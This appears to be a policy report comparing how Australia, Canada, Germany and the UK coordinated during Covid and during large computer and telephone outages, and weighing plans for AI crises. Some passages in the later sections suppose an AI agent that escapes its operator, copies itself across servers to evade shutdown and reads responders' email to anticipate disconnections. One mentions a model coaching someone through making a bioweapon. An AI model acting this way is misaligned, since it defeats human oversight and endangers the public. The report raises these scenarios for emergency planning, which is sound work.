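Ottawa's only declaration under the Emergencies Act, in February 2022, was a response to protests against Covid rules, not to the virus. Canada's experience therefore shows that a federation can run a long public health response without its national emergency statute, but not whether a declaration in 2020 would have saved lives. Canada does not appear to have held a national public inquiry comparable to Britain's, so there is less evidence about how its governments dealt with each other.

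### Australia's National Cabinet

In March 2020 Prime Minister Scott Morrison and the eight state and territory leaders began meeting as National Cabinet. Despite its name, it was a forum of nine separate governments, and each state had to carry out its decisions under the state's own laws. The states could also act alone. Western Australia closed its border to the rest of the country in April 2020 and kept some restrictions on entry until March 2022. The High Court upheld the closure when the mining magnate Clive Palmer challenged it under the constitution's guarantee of free movement between states.

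The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *COVID-19 Response Inquiry Summary Report* (2024), by an independent panel led by Robyn Kruk, judged the first months of Australia's response favourably. National Cabinet replaced an older council of governments that had become slow and rigid, and it quickly agreed limits on gatherings and hotel quarantine for travellers. Unity then faded, as Morrison failed to get the state leaders to agree on a plan for reopening and the states reopened in different ways.

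The leaders had also announced that they would gather evidence together before changing isolation and quarantine rules. According to the same summary from the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet, they never did, and public confidence suffered.

The panel thought planning could have prevented some of this. It recommended that governments agree in advance who is responsible for what, and when National Cabinet should start and stop meeting. Pearls and Irritations' *COVID 19 Response Inquiry Report*, a commentary on the inquiry, credited National Cabinet with helping leaders share the work, but said it had "papered over" some of the difficulty about roles.

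Officials below the leaders relied on the National Coordination Mechanism, which NEMA now runs. Between March 2020 and November 2022, its taskforces covered 23 areas, including aged care and essential goods. According to the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet, the panel called it an "unsung hero" of the response. The panel also found that the pandemic response was poorly integrated with the Commonwealth's general crisis arrangements, and that this contributed to the health department becoming overwhelmed at times.

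Australia's Covid-19 inquiry found that the country's rates of infection and death were among the world's lowest in the first 18 months, according to RNZ (2024). It is hard to say how much credit National Cabinet deserves for that, because Australia is an island and closed its international border early. The inquiry covered the Commonwealth's response and National Cabinet, according to the Prime Minister of Australia's *Release of the Covid-19 Inquiry Report*. It did not cover decisions that states took alone, so it did not test whether the state border closures worked.

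### Germany's emergency brake

For the first year, Chancellor Angela Merkel and the sixteen premiers agreed on the main rules at regular conferences. Their decisions had no legal force until each Land wrote them into its own regulations, and those regulations differed.

In early March 2021 the conference agreed on an "emergency brake", under which districts would tighten their rules again if infections rose too far. Several Länder applied it loosely or late. Later that month the leaders agreed on a strict Easter shutdown, which Merkel cancelled the next day with a public apology.

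In April the Bundestag used the Federation's power over infectious diseases to put the brake into federal law. If a district's seven-day total stayed above 100 new infections per 100,000 people for three days, a night curfew and federal limits on private meetings and shops applied automatically. Schools had to stop teaching in person when the rate reached 165. The law expired at the end of June, and the Federal Constitutional Court upheld its main restrictions that November.

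Germany's federal emergency brake set only minimum restrictions nationally, although it is usually described as centralisation. Local health offices still counted the infections that triggered the restrictions, and the Länder could impose stricter ones. Infections began to fall at about the time the law took effect, but vaccination, warmer weather and the rules already in force were also reducing them, so the fall is weak evidence that the law worked.

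On 12 April, the day before the federal cabinet approved the bill, a Bundestag committee held a hearing on civil protection in the pandemic. In *Stellungnahme*, Götz (2021), who chaired the Länder interior ministries' working group on disaster protection, presented the Länder's case. He argued that Germany had come through the crisis comparatively well and that federalism had let measures fit local conditions. He thought the federal division of powers had very probably helped with contact tracing and containing local outbreaks. He saw no evidence that the Federation needed more power over disaster protection, though he accepted that differing rules had needed explaining.

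In its submission, the Bundestag's *Stellungnahme* (2021), Germany's federal civil protection office (BBK) praised the local crews but wanted the levels of government to work together much earlier and more closely, with better agreed ways to exchange data.

Each submission suited the interests of the body that wrote it, but both sides saw a problem with information, whatever their views on who should be in command. Götz also reported that officials had systematic information about infections but little else, and that the federal and Land governments had developed their public data displays only during the crisis.

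### Four governments in the United Kingdom

UK ministers used public health law instead of the Civil Contingencies Act. Health is devolved, so each of the four governments decided its own restrictions. Hallett, the chair of the UK's public inquiry, concluded in a statement presenting its findings (*Module 2 report core decision making and political governance*) that using public health law allowed rapid action but also fragmented decision-making, weakened parliamentary scrutiny and confused the public.

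Not every UK minister understood that emergency powers were shared. In May 2020 Matt Hancock, the health secretary, told a colleague that public health emergencies were a reserved matter, meaning one for Westminster. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2025) pointed out that his own department had led the work on the Coronavirus Act, which gave Scottish and Northern Irish ministers powers to make their own rules.

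Until the lockdown of 23 March 2020, the UK, Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish governments mostly acted together, meeting in COBR, the UK government's emergency committee. Devolved ministers often received less than 24 hours' notice of a meeting, and their papers came too late to study. Nicola Sturgeon, then Scotland's First Minister, thought the meetings largely approved decisions that UK ministers had already taken.

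COBR then did not meet between 11 May and 21 September, while the four governments were leaving lockdown at different speeds. Mark Drakeford, the Welsh First Minister, had asked on 20 April for a weekly meeting. Some UK ministers feared regular meetings would be a "federalist trojan horse". The cabinet minister Michael Gove eventually chaired a series of calls, which most of the devolved leaders found useful. Prime Minister Boris Johnson generally stayed away because he thought meeting the First Ministers regularly would make the UK look like a small European Union. Agreements reached in his absence were provisional.

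In May the UK government gave the devolved governments one day's notice that it was replacing its "stay at home" message with "stay alert". In July the four governments agreed to draft a joint statement of their aims, and took two months to publish it.

Scientists and officials worked together much better than political leaders did. The UK's four chief medical officers had met about 274 times by February 2022, often daily in the early weeks. Chris Whitty, who held the post for England, could not recall a significant disagreement. The health ministers also spoke every week and mostly trusted each other. This cooperation continued despite poor relations between Boris Johnson and Nicola Sturgeon, which suggests that specialists can keep working together when their political leaders barely speak.

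Devolution also did not guarantee that local knowledge reached decision-makers. The UK government built a large testing site at Manchester Airport without asking local leaders whether another place would be better. Several Scottish councils complained that they had little or no part in the Scottish Government's decisions about local restrictions.

The inquiry recommended inviting the devolved governments to COBR as standard practice in emergencies that could affect the whole UK. In its March 2026 response, the UK government agreed that they should attend where relevant, but left each invitation to the chair's judgement. It also accepted that a clear four-nations structure would be needed once the acute phase of a pandemic is over. The governments would decide its form during the transition. Ministers told MPs that the devolved governments had helped to draft the response (Parallel Parliament,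 2026).

### Comparing results

The UK recorded more Covid deaths per person than any of the three federations, but this does not show that shared control worked better, because the four countries also differed in age structure, travel links, hospital capacity and how early the virus arrived. The UK is also hard to classify, because it is not a federation but four governments wrote its lockdown rules.

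Comparing the four UK nations avoids some of these problems because they faced the same virus with similar health services and broadly the same scientific advice. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry examined decisions from January 2020 to May 2022, using official records, witnesses, infection data and modelling. The table gives its findings on the second wave, from Hallett's statement and the inquiry's *Module 2 Report ‘In Brief’ summary*.

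| Nation | Decisions in autumn 2020 | The inquiry's finding |
|---|---|---|
| England | Weak local restrictions, then a national lockdown on 5 November | A short lockdown in late September or early October could have shortened the November one or possibly prevented it |
| Scotland | Strict local measures, introduced quickly | Cases grew more gradually, and Scotland avoided a nationwide autumn lockdown |
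| Wales | A two-week lockdown from 23 October, although advisers had called for further restrictions on 5 October | It came too late, and Wales had the highest age-adjusted death rate of the four from August to December |
| Northern Ireland | A four-week lockdown from 16 October, although advisers wanted six weeks; ministers extended it by a week, let it lapse for a week and then restored restrictions for two | The week's lapse coincided with a 25 per cent increase in cases |

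The three devolved governments had similar freedom to act but got quite different results. Scotland's response in the autumn is good evidence that a regional government can use that freedom well. Northern Ireland's shows the risk when a regional government's ministers can't agree. In both cases, making decisions quickly and steadily seems to have mattered more than which level of government made them. The comparison still needs some caution because it covers only four nations, which also differed in population density and existing levels of infection.

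### The case for central control

The main arguments for central control are speed and consistency. A single government can decide without first persuading three or fifteen others, and people are more likely to follow a rule when they have heard only one version of it. Britain's "stay at home" message applied everywhere in the first lockdown and achieved high compliance. Once the rules diverged, people struggled to know which ones applied to them, and the police found enforcement harder.

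Consistency matters more when people travel. Wales could set quarantine rules for its residents, but most of those who flew used English airports, and Drakeford said his government in effect had to accept London's decisions on international travel. Travellers could also land in England to avoid stricter rules in Scotland. Johnson told the inquiry that treating the UK, or at least the island of Britain, as a single unit for controlling disease would have advantages. He wanted the UK government to take charge of all four nations in a future pandemic.

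The evidence on speed is much less favourable to central control. In early 2020 the devolved governments relied on the UK government to lead, and it was slow to act. Hallett called February "a lost month". The inquiry cited modelling suggesting that locking down one week earlier would have reduced deaths in England's first wave by 48 per cent, or about 23,000. The exact figure depends on the model's assumptions, but with infections doubling every few days, it is hard to dispute that an earlier lockdown would have reduced deaths.

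Central power can also become too concentrated. Australia's Biosecurity Act gives the federal health minister extraordinary powers without Cabinet oversight. Prime Minister Scott Morrison had himself sworn in as a second health minister, partly in case the first fell ill, and took on four other portfolios. He never used the health powers, but an independent inquiry found that the appointments had undermined public confidence.

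In the UK inquiry's view, a response across the four nations could include different measures if the governments communicated openly and explained their reasons. The inquiry did not accept that different rules were a problem in themselves. People in Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland have had their own policies for more than 25 years and are used to it.

### The case for shared control

Regional governments can fit measures to local conditions, try different approaches and protect their residents from a bad decision by the central government. The evidence for the first advantage is fairly good. Scotland's local restrictions worked in autumn 2020, and Gove, who had reason to defend the UK government's position, accepted that differences in infection rates and hospital capacity could justify different decisions.

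Governments learned less from each other's experiments than they could have. Arlene Foster, Northern Ireland's First Minister, said the calls with Gove helped them learn from each other. But a government can learn from its neighbour's experiment only if somebody measures the result and shares it in time. Australia's leaders abandoned their joint plan to gather evidence, and three of the UK's four governments acted too late in the second wave, even though all four had been through the first.

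Shared control sometimes protected regions from a bad central decision. In July 2020 the UK government lifted most restrictions in England despite advice that this was risky. Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland eased theirs more slowly, which the inquiry thought improved their chances of avoiding further lockdowns. Western Australia's border closure also protected it from outbreaks in Melbourne and Sydney.

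Separate powers protect people from a common mistake only if at least one government is willing to reach its own conclusion. In the UK, that protection failed when it was most needed. All four governments could have acted sooner in March 2020, but none did. That December they worked towards shared rules for relaxing restrictions over Christmas, and continued while a more transmissible variant spread from Kent. They changed their plans only when infections had reached critical levels.

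### How far the lesson carries to AI

A week's delay in the pandemic did terrible harm, but a week was long enough for leaders to meet several times. A faulty update to an AI model could reach every hospital that uses it within minutes. If devolved ministers got only the notice they received in 2020, their invitation to COBR might arrive after most of the harm was done. Centralising power during the crisis would be no faster. After weeks of argument, Germany's brake took ten days to get from the federal cabinet into force, and that was quick for a federal law. Whoever is to act in an AI failure must therefore have the power to do so before it happens.

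Borders also work differently in an AI crisis. Queensland cannot stop a cloud service at the state line as it stopped cars in 2020, but it can disconnect its own hospitals from the service. This is less painful than closing a border because it doesn't separate families or keep people from work. Differences between regions are also easier to tolerate. If Queensland switches off a model that gives bad advice and New South Wales waits another day, the delay does not endanger patients in Brisbane.

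An attack that spreads from one hospital network to another is more like a virus, because one region's slowness can harm its neighbours. This makes the case for a common minimum rule much stronger. Such a rule might work like Germany's emergency brake, applying wherever local data crossed a national threshold and leaving regions free to do more.

Fixing an AI failure may require a single technical decision, such as the developer restoring the previous day's version of the model. It would not help for Germany's sixteen Länder to each make that decision separately, and the developer would need one government to deal with. The Länder could still help test the repaired model when the service returns. A few hospitals in one Land could try it for a day before the rest of the country relied on it, which would be a quicker and better controlled experiment than most of those in the pandemic.

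In an AI crisis, governments could still all make the same mistake, and the risk could be greater than in the pandemic. In March 2020 the UK's governments had largely the same advice and waited for the same leader to act. In an AI failure, every government might depend on the developer's account of what went wrong. A health ministry that had kept its own records of what the model recommended would have some way to check that account.

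Personal contacts would matter more in a fast-moving AI crisis than they did in the pandemic, because there would be no time to make them. The Australian panel found that the pandemic response relied heavily on existing relationships, according to a summary by the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet. Governments without such relationships had months to build them, and Drakeford had time to ask for a weekly meeting more than once. If an AI failure lasted one night, a Welsh health official who did not already know whom to call in London would probably spend much of that night finding out.

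## What did large computer and telephone failures show about coordination?

In five large computer and telephone failures, late or wrong information did more harm than missing legal powers or disputes over who should lead. The failures were a faulty security update, two attacks on public computer systems and two telephone network breakdowns. They resemble an AI emergency more closely than a flood or disease outbreak does, because the fault was in software and the harm often appeared far from its source.

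### CrowdStrike, July 2024

On 19 July 2024 CrowdStrike sent its customers a faulty update to a single configuration file. The update crashed an estimated 8.5 million Windows computers, and many kept restarting, according to iTnews' *Gov anticipates 'one or two weeks' of residual issues*. The company issued a fix in about six hours, but technicians had to repair many machines by hand.

In Australia, the CrowdStrike outage began at about 3.30 on a Friday afternoon. The federal government convened the National Coordination Mechanism, NEMA's forum for governments and companies, that night. *CROWDSTRIKE OUTAGE*, by Bunch, Ton and Lock, reports that state and territory representatives and CrowdStrike took part. The retail industry was also represented, according to the Australian Retailers Association's *Information for Australian retailers impacted by CrowdStrike*, so shops could report problems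 and hear about progress through one body. The group met again on Sunday.

An article in ANU Reporter, a university magazine, praised this coordination but pointed out that the outage had barely affected telephone networks or other critical infrastructure. A longer failure, or one that also cut off phones, would have made it much harder to keep the public informed.

In the United Kingdom, Cabinet Office officials led the response across all affected sectors, as the minister Ellie Reeves told the House of Commons (Reeves (2024), in *2024 Statement on CrowdStrike*). Senior officials held two COBR meetings without ministers on the Friday. Officials from the devolved governments met them throughout, according to the House of Lords record on Parallel Parliament (2024). That was a better start than in the pandemic. Nobody had to decide first whether the disruption was a health, transport or cyber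 emergency, even though it affected most GP surgeries and several large train companies.

Almost seven weeks after the outage, the UK government said it would assess the impact and draw lessons for future shutdowns, according to PublicTechnology's *Microsoft outage* (2024). The government does not appear to have published the results.

In Germany, a university hospital in Schleswig-Holstein cancelled planned operations, and Berlin's airport suspended flights for several hours. Some Canadian hospitals went back to paper. Neither federal government declared an emergency, and hospitals and companies did most of the repairs themselves. Much less public evidence exists about how the two governments worked with their provinces and Länder that day.

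The CrowdStrike outage was a fairly easy test of coordination. Blue screens made the problem obvious in every affected office, the company quickly admitted the fault, and everyone involved wanted the same repair.

### A disaster declaration in Anhalt-Bitterfeld

Hackers disabled the computers of Anhalt-Bitterfeld, a rural district in the German Land of Saxony-Anhalt, on 6 July 2021. The district declared a disaster three days later. The BSI called it Germany's first "cyber-catastrophe", according to DW's *Rural German district declares disaster after cyberattack* (2021).

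The district, which had about 157,000 residents, could not pay social benefits or register vehicles, and it suspended most of its work for almost two weeks, according to *SECURITY INSIGHTS* (2021), a newsletter from Myra Security, which sells protection against such attacks. DW's *Cyber attack leads to state of emergency* (2023) reported that the attack also deleted 20 years of official emails and disabled alarm systems. The formal state of disaster lasted until the end of January 2022.

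A spokesman said the district had declared a disaster to respond faster and get help from other agencies. The BSI sent staff to the site. Mutual assistance between German authorities does not legally require a disaster, although DW described the declaration as giving the district access to federal aid. The declaration probably helped more by giving the district wider powers to direct the response itself and by showing other authorities that its request was serious.

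This is good evidence that a disaster law written mainly for floods and fires can work for a computer failure. Leadership was clear because the district both ran the computers and was the disaster authority. The case is weaker evidence about coordination, because neighbouring districts still had working systems and the federal specialists had only one such disaster to handle. If the same attack had hit fifty districts, they would have competed for the BSI's analysts.

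### Newfoundland and Labrador's health system

Hackers spent two weeks inside the health system of Newfoundland and Labrador, a Canadian province, before they did any visible damage. They got in through a remote-access connection on 15 October 2021 and copied data between 26 and 29 October, IT World Canada reported. On 30 October they launched ransomware, which locks files until the owner pays. Officials had to cancel thousands of appointments, including cancer care.

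The Government of Newfoundland and Labrador led the response. It activated its emergency operations centres and worked with the provincial health information centre and the four regional health authorities, according to its *Provincial Government Response to OIPC Investigation Report* (2023). The province was already responsible for the hospitals, so it did not need Ottawa to declare an emergency.

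Newfoundland and Labrador's privacy commissioner investigated the cyberattack on the province's health network and published 34 findings in May 2023. The hackers set off alerts before they launched the ransomware, but nobody properly investigated the alerts, according to CTV News' *'Foreseeable' cyberattack on N.L. health network hit majority of province*. The investigators concluded that the hackers had probably taken information about the vast majority of the population. An earlier count, reported in Pique Newsmagazine, was nearly 58,500 people.

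Standard protections were missing or incomplete, and people in the health system knew about the weaknesses. The commissioner's report therefore called the attack "almost an inevitability", as quoted in IT Business' *Newfoundland Health wasn’t prepared for ransomware attack*.

The report was equally critical of the provincial government for waiting more than 500 days to tell the public that the attack was ransomware. Officials defended the delay by citing the continuing investigations, and they identified the group, Hive, only after the FBI had seized its infrastructure in January 2023. Some caution was reasonable while the criminals were still active, but the criminals already knew what they had done, and outside experts had guessed it. The commissioner's office found no justification for the delay and concluded that the province had broken privacy law by disclosing key details too slowly.

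### Rogers, July 2022

At 4.58 a.m. on 8 July 2022, the Canadian telecommunications company Rogers lost its core network, which carries both its mobile and fixed-line traffic. More than 12 million customers lost service, including Interac, which runs Canada's electronic payment system. Rogers restored service gradually until 7 a.m. the next day. These figures come from Xona Partners' *Assessment of Rogers Networks for Resiliency and Reliability* (2024), a review for the federal telecommunications regulator, the CRTC.

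During the sixth phase of a seven-phase network upgrade, Rogers staff removed a filter, and a flood of routing data overwhelmed the central routers. The outage was obvious, but Rogers needed 14 hours to find the cause, according to iPhone in Canada's *CRTC Report Explains the ‘Catastrophic’ Rogers Outage from 2022* (2024). Its engineers relied on the same network to reach the equipment and its error logs. Many of them also had Rogers phones, so the company had to get them SIM cards from its competitors.

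Many customers could not call 911 either. Rogers' mobile towers were still transmitting, so phones stayed connected to them instead of switching to another company's network.

An order from the federal government or a premier would not have restored service sooner, because Rogers' engineers did not yet know what to repair. Governments could do more before an outage. That September, under federal pressure, the large carriers agreed to help each other in emergencies, including by carrying each other's emergency calls.

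The CRTC also began requiring carriers to report a major outage within two hours of becoming aware of it and to send a full account within 14 days. An Australian consumer group later recommended these requirements as a model, according to the Parliament of Australia's *Risk and resiliency*. The reports would help a provincial health ministry only if carriers also sent them to the ministry or the regulator passed them on.

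In July 2024, two years after the outage, the CRTC accepted that Rogers had dealt with the cause, and Rogers confirmed that it had carried out all the recommended measures (CRTC's *Secretary General Letter addressed to Jason Ball* (2024)). Xona's review relied mainly on information from Rogers and its staff, so it is better evidence about the engineering than about how well the company kept governments informed.

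### Optus, September 2025

Australia's emergency number, Triple Zero, depends on both the federal and state governments. The Commonwealth funds call centres, run by the telephone company Telstra, that answer calls and transfer them to state police, fire or ambulance services. If a federally regulated phone network fails to deliver a call, state crews do not reach the caller.

On 18 September 2025 Optus, Australia's second-largest telephone company, began a firewall upgrade that blocked emergency calls in South Australia, Western Australia, the Northern Territory and a small part of New South Wales. Ordinary calls and data still worked. The outage lasted about 14 hours, and 455 of 605 emergency calls failed to connect, according to an independent review reported by AAP. Early reports linked four deaths to the outage, but later reports linked two.

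The warning can be traced through several accounts. Chisholm's *Senate Estimates Opening Statement* gives the federal communications department's account, and Optus's emails (Optus, 2025) give the company's. iTnews' *Telstra emergency call ops did not spot Optus triple zero outage* describes the messages to Telstra. Newell's *Optus triple-0 failure* covers what Optus knew by midnight, and RNZ (2025) covers what the states were told.

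| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| Thursday, soon after midnight | Emergency calls begin to fail |
| Thursday, about 2.20 p.m. | Optus texts Telstra about a problem, and one second later texts that it is fixed and affected only about ten calls |
| Thursday, 2.45 and 2.52 p.m. | Optus emails the federal department, first about the problem and then to say it is over, again with a figure of ten calls |
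| Thursday, by midnight | Optus knows of more than 600 affected callers |
| Friday, about 3.30 p.m. | The department learns the full impact from the regulator, ACMA |
| Friday afternoon | Western Australia's premier learns of the outage |
| Friday evening | Optus tells the public |

On the Thursday, South Australia's ambulance service noticed fewer emergency calls than usual on one line and contacted Optus. "We let them know," Premier Peter Malinauskas said, according to InDaily's *Optus outrage* (2025). Five customers had also told an Optus call centre that they could not get through, but staff did not pass the warnings on. Optus's chief executive, Stephen Rue, said that total call volumes had looked normal. The local ambulance service was better placed to detect this fault than national monitoring, which would otherwise be the obvious way to find a fault that affects many regions slightly.

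The department had already told Optus to use a different email address for such notices, and had to remind the company four days after the outage. But the content of the emails probably mattered more than the address, because an official who read that the problem was over and had affected ten calls had little reason to call a premier. On the Saturday, Optus and the department were still exchanging emails headed "Contact points during this crisis", which the Department of Infrastructure later released.

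The federal government had received the two emails, but nobody in Canberra had heard how serious the outage was. Federal minister Kristy McBain overstated the failure when she said, as The Nightly reported, that Optus had advised neither the states nor the federal government. Even after the public announcement, South Australia's police lacked the details they needed to find the people affected. Malinauskas said Optus supplied more names and addresses only after he phoned Rue himself.

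The rules also did not require companies to notify state governments of outages. According to a Department of Infrastructure situation report from that week, a company had to inform customers, other carriers, ACMA, the department, NEMA, the industry ombudsman and the emergency call operators of a major or significant local outage. Even if Optus had notified all of them promptly, a state health department might still have had to wait for one of them to pass the message on.

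After an earlier Optus outage in 2023, a Senate committee recommended an enforceable duty to inform "government, emergency services and the public" (Parliament of Australia's *Optus Network Outage* (2024)). The new outage standard required more notice than before, but on 18 September Optus did not understand its own outage well enough to give anyone accurate notice.

The independent review by the executive Kerry Schott, commissioned by Optus's board, found at least ten mistakes by Optus and its contractor Nokia. Staff had dismissed early alerts because they expected some during an upgrade. The companies took 13 hours to understand the problem, and Optus did not bring in its central crisis team until the next morning. Schott also criticised the delays in telling emergency services and governments, according to The Edge Singapore. ACMA took Optus to court in July 2026, alleging 1,005 breaches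 of its emergency call duties (ACMA (2026)).

The federal government responded with a law that lets a Triple Zero Custodian, a unit in the communications department, demand information from telephone companies and direct them before and during an outage. The law took effect on 31 October 2025 (Department of Infrastructure, 2025). Chisholm said it would let the Custodian share what it learned with state authorities and emergency services, which could fill the gap in the notification list if the Custodian's staff do share the information.

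Australia has since had further outages that affected emergency calls. Telecompaper's *Telstra faces multiple investigations after nationwide outage* reported that a nationwide Telstra outage on 8 July 2026 affected more than 600 emergency calls. The Straits Times' *Singtel-owned Optus apologises for outage that disrupted emergency calls in Australia* (2026) reported that a 76-minute Optus failure on 11 September disrupted some emergency calls across three states. It is unclear whether the states were told about these outages any sooner than about earlier ones.

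### When switching off does harm

The Rogers and Optus cases shared a technical problem that has a close parallel in AI. A phone looks for another network only when it loses its own network's signal, so a partial failure can be more dangerous for emergency calls than a complete one. Since November 2025, Australian carriers have had to shut down their towers during some core network failures so that phones will switch to another network.

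Officials in the communications department doubted that this rule would have covered the Optus outage. They also warned that a shutdown would have cut off every Optus customer in the affected areas, where only emergency calls were failing. A minister would face much the same choice when deciding whether to withdraw a hospital AI model that gives good advice on most wards but dangerous advice on one.

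### Which tasks failed most often?

| Case | Who led | Weakest task | Would more legal power have helped at the time? |
|---|---|---|---|
| CrowdStrike | NEMA in Australia, the Cabinet Office in the UK | Acting on the system, because of repairs by hand | Probably not |
| Anhalt-Bitterfeld | The district | Acting on the system | No, disaster law was enough |
| Newfoundland and Labrador | The province | Noticing, then informing the public | No, the province already had a duty to disclose |
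| Rogers | The company | Acting on the system | Probably not, since the cause was unknown |
| Optus | The company, with federal officials joining late | Noticing, then informing the public | A little, if the law had made Optus tell the states |

Repairs were slow in most of these cases, but governments could do little to speed them up once the failure had begun. The mistakes that governments or companies could have avoided were mostly in noticing problems and telling people about them. In Newfoundland and Labrador and at Optus, somebody had the first signs but did not act on them, and the public learned important facts late.

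Unclear leadership seems to have been a smaller problem. The district and the province each knew it was in charge. Optus was slow to use its own crisis team, but that was an internal company failure that a clearer division of powers between the federal government and the states would not have corrected.

The choice of cases may partly explain this pattern. In all five, whoever ran the failed system wanted it working again, so governments rarely had to compel anyone to act. Legal powers would matter much more if an AI developer refused to withdraw its model. The reviews of Rogers and Optus also mainly covered the companies, so they may have left out government mistakes.

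### A system that keeps acting

None of these failures involved a system that might resist attempts to stop it. The faulty CrowdStrike file crashed no more computers once the company had withdrawn it, and emergency calls went through again when Optus reversed its upgrade. An AI agent that had broken into a hospital network might copy itself to another server while engineers were cleaning the first, so a message that the problem was over could be wrong even if its senders believed it.

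The Newfoundland attack comes closest to an AI crisis, because people were directing it and could change their plans. But the attackers were a criminal group whose infrastructure the FBI could eventually seize. The agent that entered Australia's Medicare portal belonged to a known company, which could at least search its records. If nobody controlled an agent, investigators might have no suspect to pursue and no operator to question.

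Sharing information widely would also carry a risk that it did not carry in 2024. After a bad update, it makes sense to bring dozens of companies and nine governments into one Friday-night meeting. But if an AI agent could read any participant's email, it could learn which servers the participants planned to disconnect first. The early meetings would have to be smaller and use equipment separate from the affected network, and somebody would have to decide which state or provincial officials could join. Even without an eavesdropper, Rogers' engineers had trouble talking to each other when their network failed.

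## Should AI have its own crisis plan?

The evidence so far better supports adding a short AI annex to each country's existing plans, so AI probably should not have a full crisis plan of its own. The annex would name who gives technical advice and whom to notify, and leave hospitals, police and councils to manage the effects as they already do. The best-developed Australian proposal goes further and would create a dedicated plan. Most proposals in the four countries give regional governments little or no defined role.

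### The Australian proposal

In The Strategist's *China has an AI crisis plan. Australia should, too* (2026), Emily Grundy and Greg Sadler of the charity Good Ancestors argue that the Commonwealth should add AI incidents to the hazard list in its crisis management framework and write a separate plan for them. Sadler, the charity's chief executive, previously worked on disaster planning, according to Open Forum's *Australia needs an AI crisis plan*.

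Grundy and Sadler start their argument with the framework's definition of a cyber incident, which covers only harm to systems and data. It would exclude a model that coached someone through making a biological weapon. They say it would also exclude a model that escapes its operator's control and copies itself, because the harm comes from the model's own behaviour.

The weapon example is convincing. The self-copying example is weaker, since a model that breaks into other people's servers to copy itself has compromised those servers. The example would work better if the model copied itself onto computers somebody had legitimately rented.

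If officials treated such an event as a cyber incident anyway, the cyber security minister would lead and the Department of Home Affairs would coordinate. Home Affairs would follow the cyber plan and invite the people who deal with cyberattacks. A team that is good at expelling intruders may be little help when the urgent task is to find out who received the weapon instructions. The Medicare breach does not support this part of the argument, because it was clearly a cyber incident.

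Most of the people needed in an AI crisis, such as developers and data centre operators, do not know Australia's emergency system, and Grundy and Sadler think they should not have to deal with it for the first time during a crisis. OpenAI's warning about Medicare, for example, went to an inbox for public tips. Grundy and Sadler would build relationships with them beforehand through existing forums for operators of critical infrastructure.

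Their plan would also set out the possible responses, such as restricting a model or working with the companies that supply its computing power. For each response, officials would agree in advance who can authorise it and what else would stop working as a result. NEMA would rehearse the plan in its national exercises.

Grundy and Sadler do not give the states and territories a specific role. State officials would presumably join the National Coordination Mechanism's meetings, as they did after the CrowdStrike outage. But the plan would depend on the states' health departments, because only they could say what would stop working in their hospitals.

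### What China's plan contains

Grundy and Sadler say China is the only country with a national plan for an AI crisis, and that its 2025 plan listed AI security "alongside earthquakes and cyberattacks as a potential national disaster". The Chinese text, in Xinhua's *中共中央 国务院印发《国家突发事件总体应急预案》*, supports a weaker claim.

The plan covers natural disasters, accidents, public health emergencies and threats to social order. It classes cybersecurity incidents as accidents but does not list AI under any of the four headings. "AI security" appears later, in a long list of subjects that officials should monitor, which also includes the weather, infectious diseases, food safety and unusual financial movements.

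In *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*, Zhang, Kodama and colleagues (2025) correctly describe this as a monitoring list, but they also take it as a sign that Chinese authorities are seriously considering catastrophic AI risks. One item in a long list is weak evidence for that, though the paper also cites President Xi Jinping's April 2025 call for early warning and emergency response systems for AI.

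China therefore put AI into a general plan, so its example supports an annex at least as well as it supports a separate plan.

China's closest equivalent to a dedicated AI crisis plan is a set of guidelines for companies that provide generative AI services, issued by a national standards committee in September 2025. According to Zhang and colleagues, the guidelines sort incidents into ten categories and four levels of severity, and divide the response into four phases: prevention, monitoring, response and recovery. The newsletter AI Safety in China points out that they do not explicitly address the risks of the most advanced models.

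The general plan divides the work between the centre and the provinces as follows:

- The province where an event happens normally commands the response to the two gravest grades of emergency, and cities and counties command the rest.
- If an event crosses boundaries, the governments concerned respond jointly or the next level above them takes charge.
- Central leaders can set up a national command body when they think it necessary.
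- The central Cyberspace Administration coordinates work on network, data and information security incidents, which would probably include many AI events.

Provinces also organise their own planning. Gansu Provincial Government's *甘肃省突发事件应急预案管理实施办法* (2025) puts the province in charge of the emergency plan system across Gansu, and cities and counties in charge of it in their own areas.

China's rules on command would not transfer well, because its central government can override a province without the legal obstacles that Ottawa or Berlin would face. Its rule on reporting might transfer better. Local governments must immediately report any event that could become grave, even if it is still below the usual threshold. A similar duty could help a national office connect small faults in several German Länder, where such reporting is largely voluntary.

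It is unclear whether anyone has used the plan for an AI emergency. In early 2026 an AI agent called OpenClaw spread through Chinese technology companies and local governments. The national cyber response centre warned that the agent might misunderstand an instruction and delete emails or important production data. Central regulators quickly restricted its use in government agencies and state-owned companies, citing data security. Zhang and colleagues describe these restrictions as the work of the existing regulatory system, but say they resembled an emergency response.

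### Canadian, British and German proposals

*Preparing for the AI Crisis* (Tessari L'Allié, 2025), a paper from the non-profit AI Governance and Safety Canada (AIGS Canada), called for a permanent task force, chaired by the Prime Minister, that would include provincial premiers alongside ministers and opposition leaders. The paper is about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match or outcompete people in the real world, which it treats as possible within one to three years.

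Much of the paper covers international talks, lost jobs and tax revenue, public consultation and Canada's own computing capacity. It recommends stronger protection for critical infrastructure but does not name a lead agency for an incident or explain what the premiers would do during one. A task force of that rank could settle disputes in advance, but it would be slow to warn hospitals overnight.

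*Governing AI*, an earlier white paper from AIGS Canada, proposed an expert team that would be more useful for that purpose. The team would sit in the Privy Council Office, which serves the Prime Minister and Cabinet, and would follow AI developments, coordinate federal action and communicate with the provinces.

British proposals concentrate on the UK government. TIME reported that the Centre for Long-Term Resilience wants the government to have emergency powers over AI companies because it lacks the powers to respond to AI-enabled disasters. The think tank would also require companies to report serious incidents and the government to publish a national AI security strategy, according to Burges Salmon's *Preparing for AI emergencies*.

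The Alan Turing Institute's security centre has proposed an AI-specific crisis strategy for a different problem, people using AI to spread disinformation and incite violence after an event such as a terrorist attack (Horton, 2026, *UK urged to develop AI crisis response strategy to counter disinformation*). It is unclear what part the devolved governments would play in either proposal, but the Institute's would almost certainly have to include them, because the Scottish Government would lead the response to riots in Scotland.

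In Germany, the digital industry association Bitkom wants the federal government to make preparing for AGI a national priority, but its paper *AGI Preparedness zur nationalen Priorität machen* (2026) contains no crisis plan. Its six recommendations are mostly about competitiveness, including faster construction of data centres and more venture capital. The paper mentions the Länder only as customers that should combine their AI purchases with those of the federal government and the municipalities.

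### The case against a separate plan

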